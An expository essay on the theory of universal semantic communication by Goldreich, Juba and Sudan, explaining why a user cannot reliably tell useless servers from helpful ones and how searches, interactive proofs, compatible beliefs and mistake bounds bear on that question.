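Password-protected servers resemble only the useless servers that stay silent. Real broken printers may instead flash error codes, print pages of rubbish, or answer every file with the same error message. A server in the proof of Theorem 4.26 shows that such behaviour isn't a reliable mark of uselessness either, so a user can't use it to recognise useless servers that aren't silent.

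To build it, take any server N, however useless, and a server S with which some strategy U₀ robustly achieves the goal. Then choose a length i. The hybrid server H sorts messages from the user by their length:

- if a message has at most i bits, H does exactly what N would do, towards the user and towards the world;
- if a message is longer, H removes its first i + 1 bits and does what S would do on receiving the rest.

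H is helpful because a user who follows U₀ but puts i zeros and a one in front of every message gets perfect service from it. Each of these messages is longer than i bits, so it goes to the S inside H. But a user whose messages all have at most i bits deals only with N, so for that user H does whatever N does, whether that is printing rubbish or sending the message "paper jam" in every seventh round.

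The construction works because a helpful server only has to respond properly to the messages of one suitable user, and may do anything with everyone else's. Juba and Sudan noticed this freedom in 2007. When their server, Alice, speaks through a dictionary, she can respond in any way to messages the dictionary never produces. They showed that for problems outside PSPACE, every user Bob can meet an Alice who is helpful to some user but misleads him.

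Goldreich and colleagues use the hybrid to show that a sensing function that gives prompt warnings with all helpful servers also gives them with useless ones. They define prompt warning as strong safety (Definition 4.16). Roughly, this means that if the run is currently failing, then with probability at least 1 − ε, either a negative signal arrives within B rounds or the whole run contains at most B errors. Theorem 4.26 states that if a sensing function for U is strongly safe with every server that helps some padded version of U, then it is strongly safe with every server, except that ε may double.

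The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the sensing function fails with some server N. Then, with probability greater than 2ε, the signal stays positive for the first B rounds of a run that has more than B errors. In any such run, the errors exceed B after finitely many rounds, so we can choose n such that this failure occurs within n rounds with probability greater than 1.5ε. The user sends only finitely many messages in n rounds, each of finite length, so we can choose i large enough that, with probability greater than ε, the failure occurs within n rounds and the user sends no message longer than i bits in those rounds. Replace N with the hybrid for this i. In those runs, the user receives the same messages as before, so its sensing function fails in the same way. But the hybrid is helpful, which contradicts the assumption that the sensing function works with all helpful servers.

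Feedback that is safe with every helpful server must therefore also be safe with useless ones. An always-positive signal is weakly safe for a user who succeeds with every server in the class, but not once a useless server joins it. Such a signal cannot provide strong safety when the class of helpful servers is rich enough. Goldreich and colleagues had already found that their strong sensing functions for computational problems worked with all servers, and the theorem explains why.

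Juba reports the same result for one-shot goals and concludes from it that a user meant to work with very diverse servers needs reliable information even when a server behaves as badly as an adversary would, which led him to cryptography. He applies this to networking software that repairs its own incompatibilities. The security features it needed were ones the internet's designers had included in an optional extension called IPsec.

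### Why no finite test can work

Theorem 4.26 is about a signal that stays positive when it should not. A user deciding whether a failing printer is useless faces the opposite risk, which is rejecting a printer that would have helped. Goldreich and colleagues prove no theorem about judging a server useless, but a short argument from their hybrid server gives one.

Let the user follow any strategy U, together with any rule for declaring the server useless after finitely many rounds. The rule may draw on everything the user has sent and received, and it may toss coins. Let N be an unhelpful server, and let p be the probability that the user declares N useless, for some behaviour of the world. Then for every margin δ > 0, however small, there is a helpful server H such that, in the same world,

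Pr[the user declares H useless] ≥ p − δ.

To prove this, choose a number of rounds t so large that the user declares N useless within t rounds with probability at least p − δ/2. Such a t exists because each declaration comes after finitely many rounds. Then choose a length i so large that the user sends a message longer than i bits within those t rounds with probability at most δ/2. Let H be the hybrid of N and a helpful server S with this i. Given the same coin tosses, the user's first t rounds with H are the same as with N unless the user sends a message longer than i bits. The user therefore declares H useless with probability at least (p − δ/2) − δ/2 = p − δ.

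Suppose a user tries 500 file formats, sends a test page of at most a million bits in each, and declares the printer useless if every page comes out blank. A dead printer is certain to fail this test, and so is a printer that ignores all messages of up to a million bits but flawlessly prints whatever follows a header of 1,000,001 bits.

The proof uses an absurd header only for convenience, and a password x would work as well. Suppose the server behaves like N unless a message begins with x, in which case it behaves like S on the rest of the message. A test of t rounds finds a random password of ℓ bits with probability at most t/2^ℓ. For a million rounds and a 40-bit password, this is less than one in a million. Forty bits is five characters at eight bits each, the same length as the marker that opens a PDF file. A helpful printer can therefore seem dead through a million attempts because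 it requires the right five characters at the start of a message.

The result means that the user cannot trade one kind of error for another. Suppose it wants to write off any helpful server with probability at most 1%. Then it can declare any useless server useless with probability at most 1% as well. If it did so more often with some useless server N, it would also write off a helpful hybrid close enough to N with probability above 1%. The user could do just as well by ignoring the printer and declaring the server useless at random with probability 1%. Extending the test from a week to a year doesn't change this, because the hybrid can be built for the longer test.

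For some users, even an endless test would not be enough. If their software never sends files above a certain size, the hybrid with that size as its i behaves like N in every round, so no record of failures could distinguish the two.

A finite test cannot certify helpfulness either. A server could behave like S for t rounds and then send only empty messages. It is unhelpful for a nontrivial goal, because a user who starts using it after round t is dealing with the trivial server. But if the test lasts fewer than t rounds, the user sees only the behaviour of S.

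One assumption the argument depends on is that some pair of user and server can robustly achieve the goal, since otherwise there is no S to build into the hybrid. (Theorem 4.26 states only that the pair achieves the goal, but under Definition 4.1 the hybrid is helpful only if the pair does so robustly.) For example, if the goal is to predict fresh coin tosses without any information about them, all servers are unhelpful, and the user can safely say so before sending any messages.

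The class of user strategies must also contain the padded ones, so that some strategy in it can succeed with the hybrid. The class of all strategies a computer can carry out contains them, but a class of ten printer drivers would not, so the hybrid could be unhelpful relative to those ten.

Most importantly, the hybrids must be among the servers that the user might face. Suppose the only possibilities are the trivial server T and two printers, S₀, which prints each bit as it is, and S₁, which prints its opposite. A user who can see the output can then detect T by sending a single bit, because only T prints nothing. The argument shows that testing cannot exclude hybrids, not that they are common. A user who wants to exclude them, or to treat them as improbable, needs some other source of knowledge about which servers there are.

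We fix the user's rule first and then build a hybrid that the rule misjudges, so the hybrid may be different for every rule and no single one has to fool every user. A user can expose the hybrid with the million-bit threshold, for example, by sending it the right longer message. But whenever the user stops testing, there are other hybrids it has not yet exposed.

### Why a server cannot prove that it is incapable

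A server cannot prove that it is unable to help just by sending a message that says so. Suppose a printer is designed to report "out of ink" when its cartridge is empty, so that the user can go elsewhere. A printer with a full cartridge can send the same message, and the user has only the message to go by.

The point generalises, although Goldreich and colleagues do not say so. In their model, a server is just a strategy that turns incoming messages into outgoing ones. A server with all the abilities of an incapable server N, and some more, can follow any strategy that N can, for example by running N's program and sending its output. The user and the world receive the same messages with the same probabilities either way. Any examination that leads the user to classify N as incapable will therefore lead it to classify the abler server as incapable just as often.

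This imitation is more complete than the hybrid's. A hybrid has to remain helpful, so it must respond differently from N to at least one message. A server that only has to remain able can copy N's response to every message forever, so no margin of error δ is necessary, and even a user who tries all possible messages will not find a difference. The silent solver, which works out every answer and sends none, imitates the trivial server in this way.

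Ability is easier to demonstrate than inability because a capable server can imitate an incapable one, but not the reverse. For example, a strong server can always fail the test that Juba and Sudan devised for a teacher and a student, which no weak server can pass. Likewise, a woman can prove that she speaks Hungarian by speaking it. If she looks puzzled when someone addresses her in Hungarian, she may not know the language, or she may not want to talk.

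Behaviour can sometimes show that a server lacks an ability, when no possible server combines that behaviour with that ability. Suppose everyone knows that each printer in an office holds one cartridge, either red or black. A red page then shows that the printer cannot print a black one until somebody changes the cartridge. Speed can also be evidence of incapacity. In the model, every strategy responds within one round, however much computation it requires, so an imitator is never late. A real machine that had to run another machine's program might take longer than the original, and a prompt reply would then show that the machine was not an imitator.

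In these cases, the user can rule out the imitator because it already knows that no printer has room for two cartridges, or that no machine could run the copied program fast enough. The user may have a similar reason to believe the message "out of ink". Manufacturers seldom gain from printers that report full cartridges as empty, and a user who knows this can reasonably go and look for ink. The user's confidence comes from what it knows about manufacturers, because a printer with a full cartridge could have sent the same message.

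## The search that succeeds with any helpful server, and why it never reports a useless one

A user that knows nothing about printer manufacturers can still print its page. Goldreich and colleagues have the user look for a strategy that works rather than identify the printer. It tries one strategy after another, switching when the signals are bad and staying when they are good. Given suitable sensing, it ends up printing with any helpful printer, but it keeps trying forever if the printer is useless.

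### One strategy after another

Theorem 4.6 gives conditions under which a single user strategy achieves a compact goal with every server in a class 𝒮. A computer must be able to list the strategies in 𝒰 as U₁, U₂, U₃ and so on, and to work out a sensing function and a grace period for each. For every server in 𝒮, at least one listed strategy must have strongly viable sensing. The sensing must also be safe with all servers in 𝒮. (The theorem asks for safety only where a strategy suits some server, but the proof uses it for every strategy on the list, because a wrong strategy with an always-positive signal would hold the user forever.)

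The universal user begins with U₁. Whenever it starts a strategy Uᵢ, it computes the grace period from the size of the current state and ignores all signals for that long. It then keeps following Uᵢ until the first negative signal, when it starts Uᵢ₊₁.

Suppose the list begins with plain text, PostScript and PDF, every grace period is 10 rounds, and the printer reads only PDF. The user starts with plain text in round 1, ignores the signals through round 11, gets a negative one in round 12 and starts PostScript in round 13. PostScript fails on the same schedule, so the user starts PDF in round 25. Rubbish left in the queue may spoil the first few pages, but the user ignores the signals through round 35. If the queue has cleared by then, every later signal is positive and the user sends PDF forever.

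Safety ensures that the user never settles on a failing strategy. If it stayed with Uᵢ forever, it would get no negative signals after the grace period, but safe sensing produces infinitely many in a failing run. So in a failing run, the user leaves every strategy after finitely many rounds (Claim 4.6.2). Viability ensures that the user never leaves a strategy whose sensing is perfectly viable with the server. A failing run therefore has probability 0, because the user would have to leave every strategy on the list, including one that it never leaves. The user spoils only finitely many pages along the way, which a compact goal allows.

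The user may also settle earlier, on a strategy that happens to work for the particular pages the world sends. Safety alone makes such a run a success.

If the sensing also gives prompt warnings, the number of errors is limited. With perfectly reliable signals, a user whose suitable strategy stands at place i makes on average at most 2Bᵢ + 4(B₁ + … + Bᵢ₋₁) errors, according to the proof of Theorem 4.17. If every Bᵢ is 10, that is 180 errors for the fifth strategy and almost 40 million for the millionth. The user doesn't know i, so it can't use this limit to decide when to give up on the server.

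The order of the list affects how long the search takes but not whether it eventually succeeds. Goldreich and colleagues suggest putting the most plausible strategies first, so that a good guess spares the user the rest of the list and a bad one only delays success. They offer such a user as a proof that success is possible and don't recommend building one. Password-protected servers make long searches unavoidable in general, though Juba and Sudan (2010), in *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs*, look for faster ones where the parties' beliefs are compatible.

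### Why dropped strategies get another chance

A single pass through the list is risky if viability holds only with probability 2/3. After reaching the right format, the user could get a late false alarm and move on, losing the one format it needed with probability up to 1/3.

Goldreich and colleagues therefore have the user return to earlier strategies, in an order such as 1, then 1, 2, then 1, 2, 3, then 1, 2, 3, 4, and so on. The third strategy, for example, comes up at places 6, 9 and 13, and infinitely often after that. As with repeated late alarms, the probability that the user drops the right strategy k times is at most 3⁻ᵏ, so on average the user needs to start it at most 1.5 times. Safety ensures that the user leaves each failing strategy after finitely many rounds, so the user can always return to the right one.

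Returning to earlier strategies also lets the user succeed where a single pass could fail, even with perfect viability. Robust achievement requires success from every starting state, including states where the user's memory already places it at the hundredth strategy but only the third works with the server. A user that only moved forward would never reach the third.

With this change, dropping a format hardly rules out even the format itself, because the user tries something else for a while and then returns to that format.

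### The same search with a useless server

If the universal user is connected to a dead printer, every run fails. Provided its sensing is safe with dead printers too, the user leaves each strategy after finitely many rounds and keeps switching forever. It never stops and outputs "useless" because the procedure has no step for doing so. Adding one, such as stopping after a million switches, would make the user abandon some helpful printers.

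In a single pass with 12 rounds per format, the user has dropped 83 formats after 1,000 rounds. Its record would be the same with a printer that reads only the millionth format on the list and prints blank pages for all the others. The two runs first differ after about 12 million rounds.

With any server in 𝒮, the user switches forever with probability 0. If the user did switch forever, the server would therefore be outside 𝒮, barring an event of probability 0. But no one ever has an endless record of switches, and a server outside 𝒮 is not necessarily incapable.

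A successful run doesn't show that the server is helpful, either. The printer that locks permanently on its first malformed file is unhelpful by Definition 4.1. But if the user's first format happens to be the right one, the user never sends a malformed file and every file prints correctly, so the search settles and the run succeeds. The user has seen only one behaviour of the world, from one starting state, and helpfulness has to hold for all behaviours and starting states.

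Some users don't find out that they have succeeded. Goldreich and colleagues describe goals that allow any number of wrong outputs in a session as long as the right one appears at some point. If printing is such a goal, the user can waste as much paper as it likes. It sends the page in the first format in its first session, in the first two formats in its second, and so on. If the printer reads the fifth format, every session from the fifth onwards succeeds. The user needs no sensing for this (Proposition 4.14), and if the world sends back no information, the user can't tell the printer from a paper shredder.

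### Learning in the limit

In learning theory, a learner can succeed without ever being certain that it has. E. Mark Gold's *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967) studies a learner who receives information about an unknown language piece by piece and names a grammar after each one. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, it always names the same correct grammar. It need not know that it has reached that point, because the next piece of data could always prove its grammar wrong. One of Gold's methods is to go through a list of grammars and name the first that fits all the data so far. The universal user does something similar with strategies.

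Goldreich and colleagues complain that this similarity, which is in the solution and not the problem, has confused some readers. Gold's learner has to name a correct grammar, whereas the user has to get its pages printed, which it may do without ever finding a correct description of the printer.

Still, the comparison helps show which claims about a server a user could hope to settle. The philosopher Kevin Kelly, in *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* (1996), classifies hypotheses by what a method can do with data that keep arriving. A method verifies a hypothesis with certainty if it eventually halts with "yes" when the hypothesis is true and never does so when it is false. It refutes a hypothesis with certainty if it eventually halts with "no" when the hypothesis is false and never does so when it is true. "Somebody will get a page out of this printer" is verifiable but not refutable, because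 one printed page proves it and no number of blank ones disproves it. Its negation, "Nobody ever will", is therefore refutable but not verifiable.

"The user will eventually stop switching" is harder, since no finite record can prove or refute it. Kelly's framework has a weaker standard, verification in the limit, under which a method's answers must settle on "yes" exactly when the hypothesis is true. A simple method meets this standard by answering "no" in every round with a switch and "yes" in every round without one. If the switching stops, the answers settle on "yes". If it goes on forever, they never settle on "yes", though they may alternate forever instead of settling on "no".

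If nothing restricts the signals, no method can settle on the right answer in both cases, so even a user with unlimited time can't count on settling on the right diagnosis. To see why, suppose some method could, and let an adversary control the signals. The adversary sends only positive signals until the method answers "it will stop". The method has to give this answer eventually, or it would be wrong about a run in which the positive signals continued forever. The adversary then sends only negative signals until the method answers "it will go on", which it has to do for the same reason. By repeating this, the adversary makes the method change its answer infinitely often, so it never settles.

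### Checking an answer from a stranger

Juba and Sudan's delegated computations are one-shot goals, so the user has to be confident of success before it stops. It has to find L(x), the right answer (0 or 1) to a question x about one of the hardest problems in PSPACE. It doesn't know how to put the question to the server, and it can't tell whether an answer is right just by looking at it.

Interactive proofs solve the problem of recognition by letting a weak questioner test a powerful answerer's claim with random questions, which almost always expose a false claim. In a well-known example devised by Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson, the answerer claims that two networks are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The questioner secretly picks one of the networks at random, shuffles its labels, and asks which of the two it came from. If the networks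 do differ, a powerful answerer can always tell. If they are the same up to relabelling, the shuffled copy gives no information about which network was picked, so any answer is right with probability 1/2. An answerer with a false claim therefore has about a one in a billion chance of passing 30 such tests.

For PSPACE, the tests involve polynomials. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found the method, and Adi Shamir extended it to the whole class. In its simplest form, the answerer claims that a polynomial g in n variables adds up to K over all 2ⁿ ways of setting the variables to 0 or 1, where all arithmetic is modulo a large prime q. The questioner then proceeds as follows:

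- it asks for the one-variable polynomial g₁(X) that remains after summing over every variable except the first, and checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = K;
- it picks a random number r, fixes the first variable at r, and asks the answerer to justify the value g₁(r) in the same way, one variable at a time;
- when it has fixed all the variables, it computes g itself and compares.

If K is wrong, the answerer must send a wrong polynomial to pass the check on K. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so the claim about g₁(r) is also false, except with probability at most d/q. Over n variables, a false claim passes every check with probability at most nd/q. With 20 variables, degree 3 and a prime above one billion, that probability is less than 60 in a billion, even though the sum has more than a million terms.

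The two sides of an interactive proof share a language. Juba and Sudan replace the shared language with a search. Their user tries combinations of an interpreter (a program that puts questions to the server and reads its replies), a time limit and a guess b at the answer L(x). For each combination, the user runs an interactive proof that L(x) = b, asking the questions itself and getting the replies from the server through the interpreter. The server only has to answer questions about L, because working out the best reply in such a proof is a PSPACE problem, which the user can rephrase as a question about L.

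The time limits keep a slow interpreter from blocking the others. In the fifth phase, for example, the first five interpreters get 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 steps, and these limits double in each later phase. The user repeats every proof many times and accepts b only if most repetitions succeed.

Alongside the search, the user runs a brute-force algorithm that finds L(x) without the server's help in 2^p(n) steps, where n is now the length of x and p is some polynomial. This guarantees that the user stops. It also limits how many times a hostile server can try to pass off a false proof. With unlimited tries, the server might eventually succeed. The repetitions make the probability of being fooled in any one phase so small that, even over 2^p(n) phases, the probability of a wrong answer is negligible with any server. With a helpful server, the user finishes in expected polynomial time (Theorem 2.3).

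With a useless server, the user eventually stops, but only because it has solved the problem unaided. If p(n) is 100 and the user takes a billion steps per second, this takes about 40 trillion years. The user then has the right answer but still can't tell whether the server was useless, because the right interpreter for it may have come too late in the list.

Juba and Sudan show that no fixed k would let the user give up much sooner, after nᵏ steps, and still succeed with every helpful server (Proposition A.1). Consider a server that answers a question of m bits only if m²ᵏ zeros follow it. It is helpful, since adding zeros takes only polynomial time. With k = 2 and a question of 100 bits, the user has 10,000 steps and the server requires 100 million zeros, so the user can only get answers to questions shorter than 10 bits. If it still always got the right answer to the original question,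 it would have reduced a hard question to much shorter ones. Repeating the reduction would then solve every problem in PSPACE quickly without any server, which hardly anybody believes is possible.

Program checkers, which Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan introduced in 1989, offer another form of sensing. A checker tests a program's answer by running the program on other inputs. Goldreich and colleagues use checkers with servers that have no memory (Example 4.12). Checkers need this restriction because they rely on the program answering each question the same way whatever came before, and a server with memory could vary its wrong answers depending on earlier questions. A user that can reset the server before each question avoids this problem. Despite the restriction, checkers exist even for the hardest problems solvable in exponential time, a class that most theorists believe is larger than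 PSPACE. When a checker finds a fault, the fault may be in the program's answer to another input, so the answer being tested could still be right.

### Outside PSPACE, even success is unreliable

For any problem L outside PSPACE, every user fails with some server in a broad enough class of helpful ones (Theorem 2.5). To prove this, Juba and Sudan start with a user that is fast with some helpful server and wrong with probability at most 1/3 with any server. Let m be the user's expected number of steps with the helpful server. The user takes more than 6m steps with probability less than 1/6, since otherwise its expected number of steps would exceed m. They then replace the helpful server with one that chooses every message to maximise the chance that the user stops within 6m steps. With this server, the user stops in time with probability above 5/6, so it stops in time with the right answer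 with probability above 5/6 − 1/3 = 1/2.

A computer with polynomial memory can work out the hurrying server's messages and the user's reactions, so it can calculate how likely the user is to output 1 in time and answer the question accordingly. L is therefore in PSPACE after all.

If L is outside PSPACE, any user that is fast with helpful servers gives wrong answers too often with some server. That server might help nobody, in which case one could dismiss the failure. Juba and Sudan rule out this objection with an early form of the hybrid server, which is helpful but sends the misleading replies to short messages. Sudan cautions in his slides that the argument produces only finitely many mistakes.

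The converse shows that dropping the requirement that a hostile server never fool the user gains nothing here, even though all the servers are assumed to be helpful. A helpful server that the user misunderstands can do as much damage as a hostile one.

### What an answer shows, and what silence shows

According to Sudan's slides, if an attempt at an interactive proof succeeds, then f(x) = b, and if it fails, either the interpreter or the guess b is wrong. The second conclusion holds only if the server is helpful. With a useless server, the user should expect the proof to fail even when the interpreter and the guess are both correct.

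This asymmetry comes from the check's two guarantees. The first is that a false answer almost never passes, and it holds for every server and every interpreter, so the user can rely on it without knowing anything about them. The second is that a right answer passes, but it holds only for a helpful server with a suitable interpreter. The user doesn't know whether it has these, so it can't conclude anything from the second guarantee when nothing passes.

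Every universal user for a one-shot goal has such a check, even if nobody designed one. Goldreich and colleagues point out that the user's own decision to stop is a safe and viable sensing function, because a universal user almost never stops without having succeeded. They add that if the class contains all helpful servers, the decision is also safe with every other server. Stopping therefore certifies success, but a user that hasn't stopped may either have a useless server or not yet have reached a suitable strategy in its list.

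However, a proof that L(x) = 1 certifies only the answer for x, and the server may ignore the next question. The proof also doesn't show that the user understands the server in general. The user has learned to get answers it can verify, but Juba and Sudan explicitly reject the conclusion that it has learned the server's language.

Negative results are even weaker evidence when the server is fallible. Juba and Sudan also consider a server with no more computing power than the user, but with some accumulated "wisdom" that lets it solve a fraction of the instances. For example, the user might want to know whether a set of logical constraints has a solution. The user can easily check any solution the server returns. If it returns none, the constraints may have no solution, the instance may have been beyond the server, or the user may have translated the question badly.

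The user in this setting judges each translation by how often it yields solutions over many instances. If a suitable translation would yield solutions for at least 10% of instances, the user keeps one that does so for at least 5% of a large enough batch and otherwise moves on to the next. A single unanswered question is therefore almost no evidence against a translation, but a whole batch of them is good evidence against that one way of translating.

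## When failure does count: limited classes of servers and prior probabilities

The objection is that real users can treat failure as evidence like any other, because they deal with a limited range of servers and have some idea how common each kind is. Most people who have tried every format on an office printer and got only blank pages don't go on to try a million-bit header. They conclude that the printer is broken, and they are usually right. A hybrid server could mislead them only if it were among the printers they might face, and no such printer is sold.

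The theory allows for this objection. Goldreich and colleagues prove their main result for any class of suitably helpful servers, however small, and expect well-motivated restrictions to make the search faster. Sudan, in *Communication Amid Uncertainty*, likewise assumes that both parties know which pairings the adversary may choose, so a system needn't work for any others. He gives the example of a tourist who asks for directions in a city whose language she doesn't speak, but who will recognise her destination when she reaches it. A sensible resident uses only a few simple words. Suppose there are three, and the tourist knows that they mean "straight", "left" and "right" in some order. She can then try all six interpretations from the same corner, and if none leads to her destination, the directions were wrong.

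### A third printer that prints nothing

The same kind of reasoning applies to the two printers from the framework, S₀ (which prints the bit it receives) and S₁ (which prints the opposite). Here the class also includes the trivial server T as a dead printer, and the user learns only whether each page came out right. The user passes its first bit on unchanged and gets the verdict in round 3. If the verdict is bad, the user inverts the bit it receives in round 3 and gets the verdict on that bit in round 5. The first verdict is good with S₀, while S₁ produces a bad verdict and then a good one. Only T produces two bad verdicts, so after five rounds the user knows for certain that it has the dead printer.

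The first bad verdict ruled out only S₀, and the second ruled out S₁. The same elimination works for larger classes, and it follows from Claim 4.6.1, the strongest negative inference in the theory. Suppose that every helpful server in the class has strongly and perfectly viable sensing with at least one of the strategies U₁, …, U_k. If the user tries all k strategies and gets a negative signal after the grace period of each, the server is not one of the helpful ones. The list of strategies must be finite, but the class can be infinite. For example, it could contain thousands of models that print and infinitely many machines that don't, as long as every model that prints reads one of three formats.

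If viability holds only with probability 2/3, the user can give each strategy k chances. The risk of rejecting a helpful server is then at most 3⁻ᵏ, by the earlier bound on repeated false alarms. This bound doesn't grow with the length of the list of strategies, because the user rejects a helpful server only if the strategy that suits it raises a false alarm all k times.

A small change to the class can undo this conclusion. Suppose the class also includes a fourth printer, which prints a bit correctly only if the user puts a 1 in front of it and otherwise prints nothing. The user's two attempts sent single bits, so this printer would also have produced two bad verdicts. The user therefore needs a third attempt before it can call its printer dead, but if it doesn't know that such printers exist, it will stop after two and may be wrong. The user also relies on the description of the class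 to call the printer "dead", because a printer that could print but never did would produce the same verdicts.

### Passwords of limited length

A password-protected server helps only when a message begins with the right string, so the user has to search for that string. If the user knows that every password has exactly 20 bits, they can try them all in about 12 days at one attempt per second. If the printer has still printed nothing by then, no 20-bit password unlocks the server. With 40 bits, the same proof takes about 35,000 years.

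Assuming that the password has at most 20 bits is safer than assuming that it has exactly 20, but it makes the search longer. If the password is only 12 bits long, a message that starts with a 20-bit string will open the server when the first 12 bits match. The other eight bits then reach the printer as part of the file and may spoil it. The user therefore has to try each length separately, which takes about 2.1 million attempts, or 24 days. If the printer might also use any one of ten formats, the search takes eight months.

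With a connection fast enough for a billion attempts a second, the user can try every 40-bit password in 18 minutes, but trying every 80-bit password would take 38 million years.

The search also has to be complete. After 1,048,575 wrong guesses, one 20-bit password is left, and a helpful printer with that password would have been silent all along. Failures certify that a server is useless if every helpful server in the class had at most a tiny probability of producing them. They only support that conclusion if helpful servers were merely less likely to produce them than useless ones. With one password left, the user has strong support but won't have a certificate unless that password fails too.

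The user must have learned the 20-bit limit on password length from something other than the search, because a printer with a 21-bit password would also stay silent for all 12 days.

### Which users does the server expect?

A limit on length treats all strings alike, but designers seldom pick strings at random. Juba and Sudan ask why a server would require a password at all. A designer who wants to keep strangers out intends the search to be long. But PostScript printers expect a file to begin with "%!PS-Adobe" because their designers assumed users would send that string, not because they wanted to deter anyone.

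Their theory of compatible beliefs expresses this difference in numbers. Each server S comes with a probability distribution Q over user strategies, which describes the users it is meant for. The user has its own distribution P over the strategies that it thinks a typical server would serve. Since P and Q are both about users, one can compare them directly. Their agreement is

α(P, Q) = Σ_U min{P(U), Q(U)},

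which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Suppose the user gives plain text a probability of 0.5, PostScript 0.3 and PDF 0.2, while the printer's designer expected PostScript with probability 0.1 and PDF with 0.9. The agreement is then 0 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3.

Juba and Sudan analyze this for delegated computations. Their user draws strategies at random from P instead of going through a fixed list, runs each for a limited time and checks the results with an interactive proof. Let t be the average time a user drawn from Q needs with the server. A user drawn from Q takes longer than 2t/α with probability at most α/2, since otherwise the average would exceed t. P and Q have a total probability of α in common, so a strategy drawn from P finishes within 2t/α with probability at least α − α/2 = α/2. On average, the user needs at most 2/α draws to find such a strategy. Its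 total running time grows only polynomially in 1/α (Theorem 7).

A user that can't decide between two distributions can mix them half and half. At worst, this halves the agreement it would have had with the better distribution.

A user can also apply the theorem to judge servers that fail, though Juba and Sudan don't use it this way. Suppose the user assumes a value for t and an agreement of at least 0.3. Each draw is then good with probability at least 0.15, so the probability that thirty draws are all bad is at most 0.85³⁰, which is less than 1%. If thirty strategies have failed, each with ample time and enough repetitions to make bad luck negligible, the user has good reason to think that one of its assumptions was false. Either the server doesn't serve its intended users within time t, or those users are very different from the ones the user had in mind.

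A broken printer violates the first assumption, and so does a server that Juba and Sudan call "narrow-minded", whose designer drew the password at random and should realise that hardly anyone will guess it. A printer for an unfamiliar market violates the second assumption, although it works perfectly for its own customers. The thirty failures are evidence against the assumptions taken together, but the user can't tell from them which one is wrong.

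The user may not know t or α. If it has no idea what the designer expected, it can spread its probability over all programs, giving more to the shorter ones. But its agreement with a server that serves only one strategy, described in 20 bits, is then about 1 in 420 million, so it should expect a long run of failures even from a server that could help.

Failure would be more informative with a server that worked with many kinds of user. Juba and Sudan construct one for computational problems. Each user begins its message by describing, in a fixed language, the type of question it is about to ask, and the server translates. A laptop similarly recognises a USB device by its identifier. The number of users such a server can help grows exponentially with the length of their descriptions, so a user that failed with it would have reason to be surprised. But Juba pointed out in 2013 that nobody yet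 knew how to design servers that work well with natural families of user strategies, except for trivial goals.

Without some shared expectation, the user can't do much better than a long search. Juba and Vempala, in *Semantic Communication for Simple Goals is Equivalent to On-line Learning*, consider classes so varied that, for any distribution over user strategies, there is a server with which a random draw makes headway with probability at most ε. A user who runs strategies from a prepared list, and wants at least a probability δ of making headway with every server, must try at least

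1 / (ε(1 + 1/δ))

of them. With ε at one in a million and δ at 1/2, that is more than 333,000. If the servers also look alike until the user makes headway, it gains little by adapting its choices along the way. In a class like this, a thousand failures are perfectly normal for a user with a helpful server.

### Twenty-one failures against a million strategies

In other classes, a few failures can rule out an enormous number of strategies. Juba and Vempala's main result concerns goals in which each round is a separate session. The user receives a message, replies, and immediately learns whether the signal is positive. They prove that finding a good strategy for such goals is equivalent to online learning, where a learner predicts the values of an unknown function on one input after another and learns after each prediction only whether it was right. A learner has mistake bound m if it makes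 at most m mistakes, whichever function in the class is the right one and whatever the order of the inputs.

Such a learner becomes a user if we treat the incoming message as the input, the reply as the prediction and the signal as the verdict on the prediction. Suppose some strategy U* in the class has viable sensing with the server, with no false alarms after the first round. Whenever the user sends what U* would have sent, the signal is positive. So if the signal is negative, U* would have sent something else, and the learner can count its prediction as a mistake. A positive signal does not show that the prediction was what U* would have sent, because other replies may work too. The learner must therefore revise its hypothesis only after mistakes, which is easy to arrange. It then receives at most m negative signals, and if the sensing is also safe, the user makes at most m + 1 errors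 (Theorem 8).

The proof has a consequence that Juba and Vempala do not state. If the user receives m + 1 negative signals, no strategy in the class has viable sensing with this server, not even the ones the user never tried. This count leaves out a negative signal in the first round, because it may concern what happened before the user started.

For example, suppose a printer has two paper trays, and the user must name the right tray for each page. The user doesn't know the rule that assigns pages to trays, but has 1,048,576 candidate rules, one of which is right if the printer works. For each page, the user names the tray given by most of the remaining candidates. After a negative signal, the user eliminates every candidate that gave that tray, which is at least half of those left. At most one candidate remains after 20 negative signals, and the 21st eliminates it too. A dead printer spoils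 every page, so the user can conclude after 21 pages that it doesn't work.

The search for a 20-bit password has the same number of candidates but takes more than a million attempts, because there are a million possible replies and each failure excludes only the strategies that would have sent that particular one. When only two replies are possible, a user who knows that one is wrong also knows that the viable strategy would have sent the other.

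Juba and Vempala prove that if any of |Y| messages might be the right reply to any input, then for every user there is a server in the corresponding class with which the user makes at least |Y|/2 errors in the worst case. They apply this to strategies that transform a string of bits linearly, so that each bit of the reply is a sum, without carrying, of certain bits of the input. For strings of 20 bits, a user who learns only "right" or "wrong" may need more than 524,000 mistakes to find the right strategy. If negative feedback also identified one incorrect bit in the reply, 400 mistakes would be enough. By the same reasoning as before, a 401st would rule out every linear strategy.

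Counting votes is practical with a million candidates, but some classes are too large for it. A linear threshold strategy multiplies several measurements by fixed weights, adds the results and replies "yes" if the total reaches a cut-off. With ten weights and a cut-off, each a whole number between −511 and 511 (as in one of Juba and Vempala's cases), there are about 2¹¹⁰ such strategies. A majority vote would find the right one after at most 109 mistakes, if any computer could count the votes. Juba and Vempala use convex optimisation to get an efficient learner whose mistake bound grows only polynomially with the number and length of the weights. For most natural classes of yes-or-no strategies, however, efficient learners don't exist if standard assumptions in cryptography are correct. The user may then have received enough negative signals to refute the class but be unable to compute that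 they refute it.

Juba's self-repairing network software relies on a different restriction, a limit on the length of patches. When a network switches to a new packet format, the software looks for a patch, a short program that converts packets from the old format to the new one. Few passwords fit into a short program, so the search can be manageable. The network sometimes drops packets even when their format is correct, so the software can't reject a patch after a single failure. But if it thoroughly tests every patch up to the maximum length and none works, it can rule out a short patch. The network may be down, or the new format may need a longer patch.

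### How far a thousand failures move a probability

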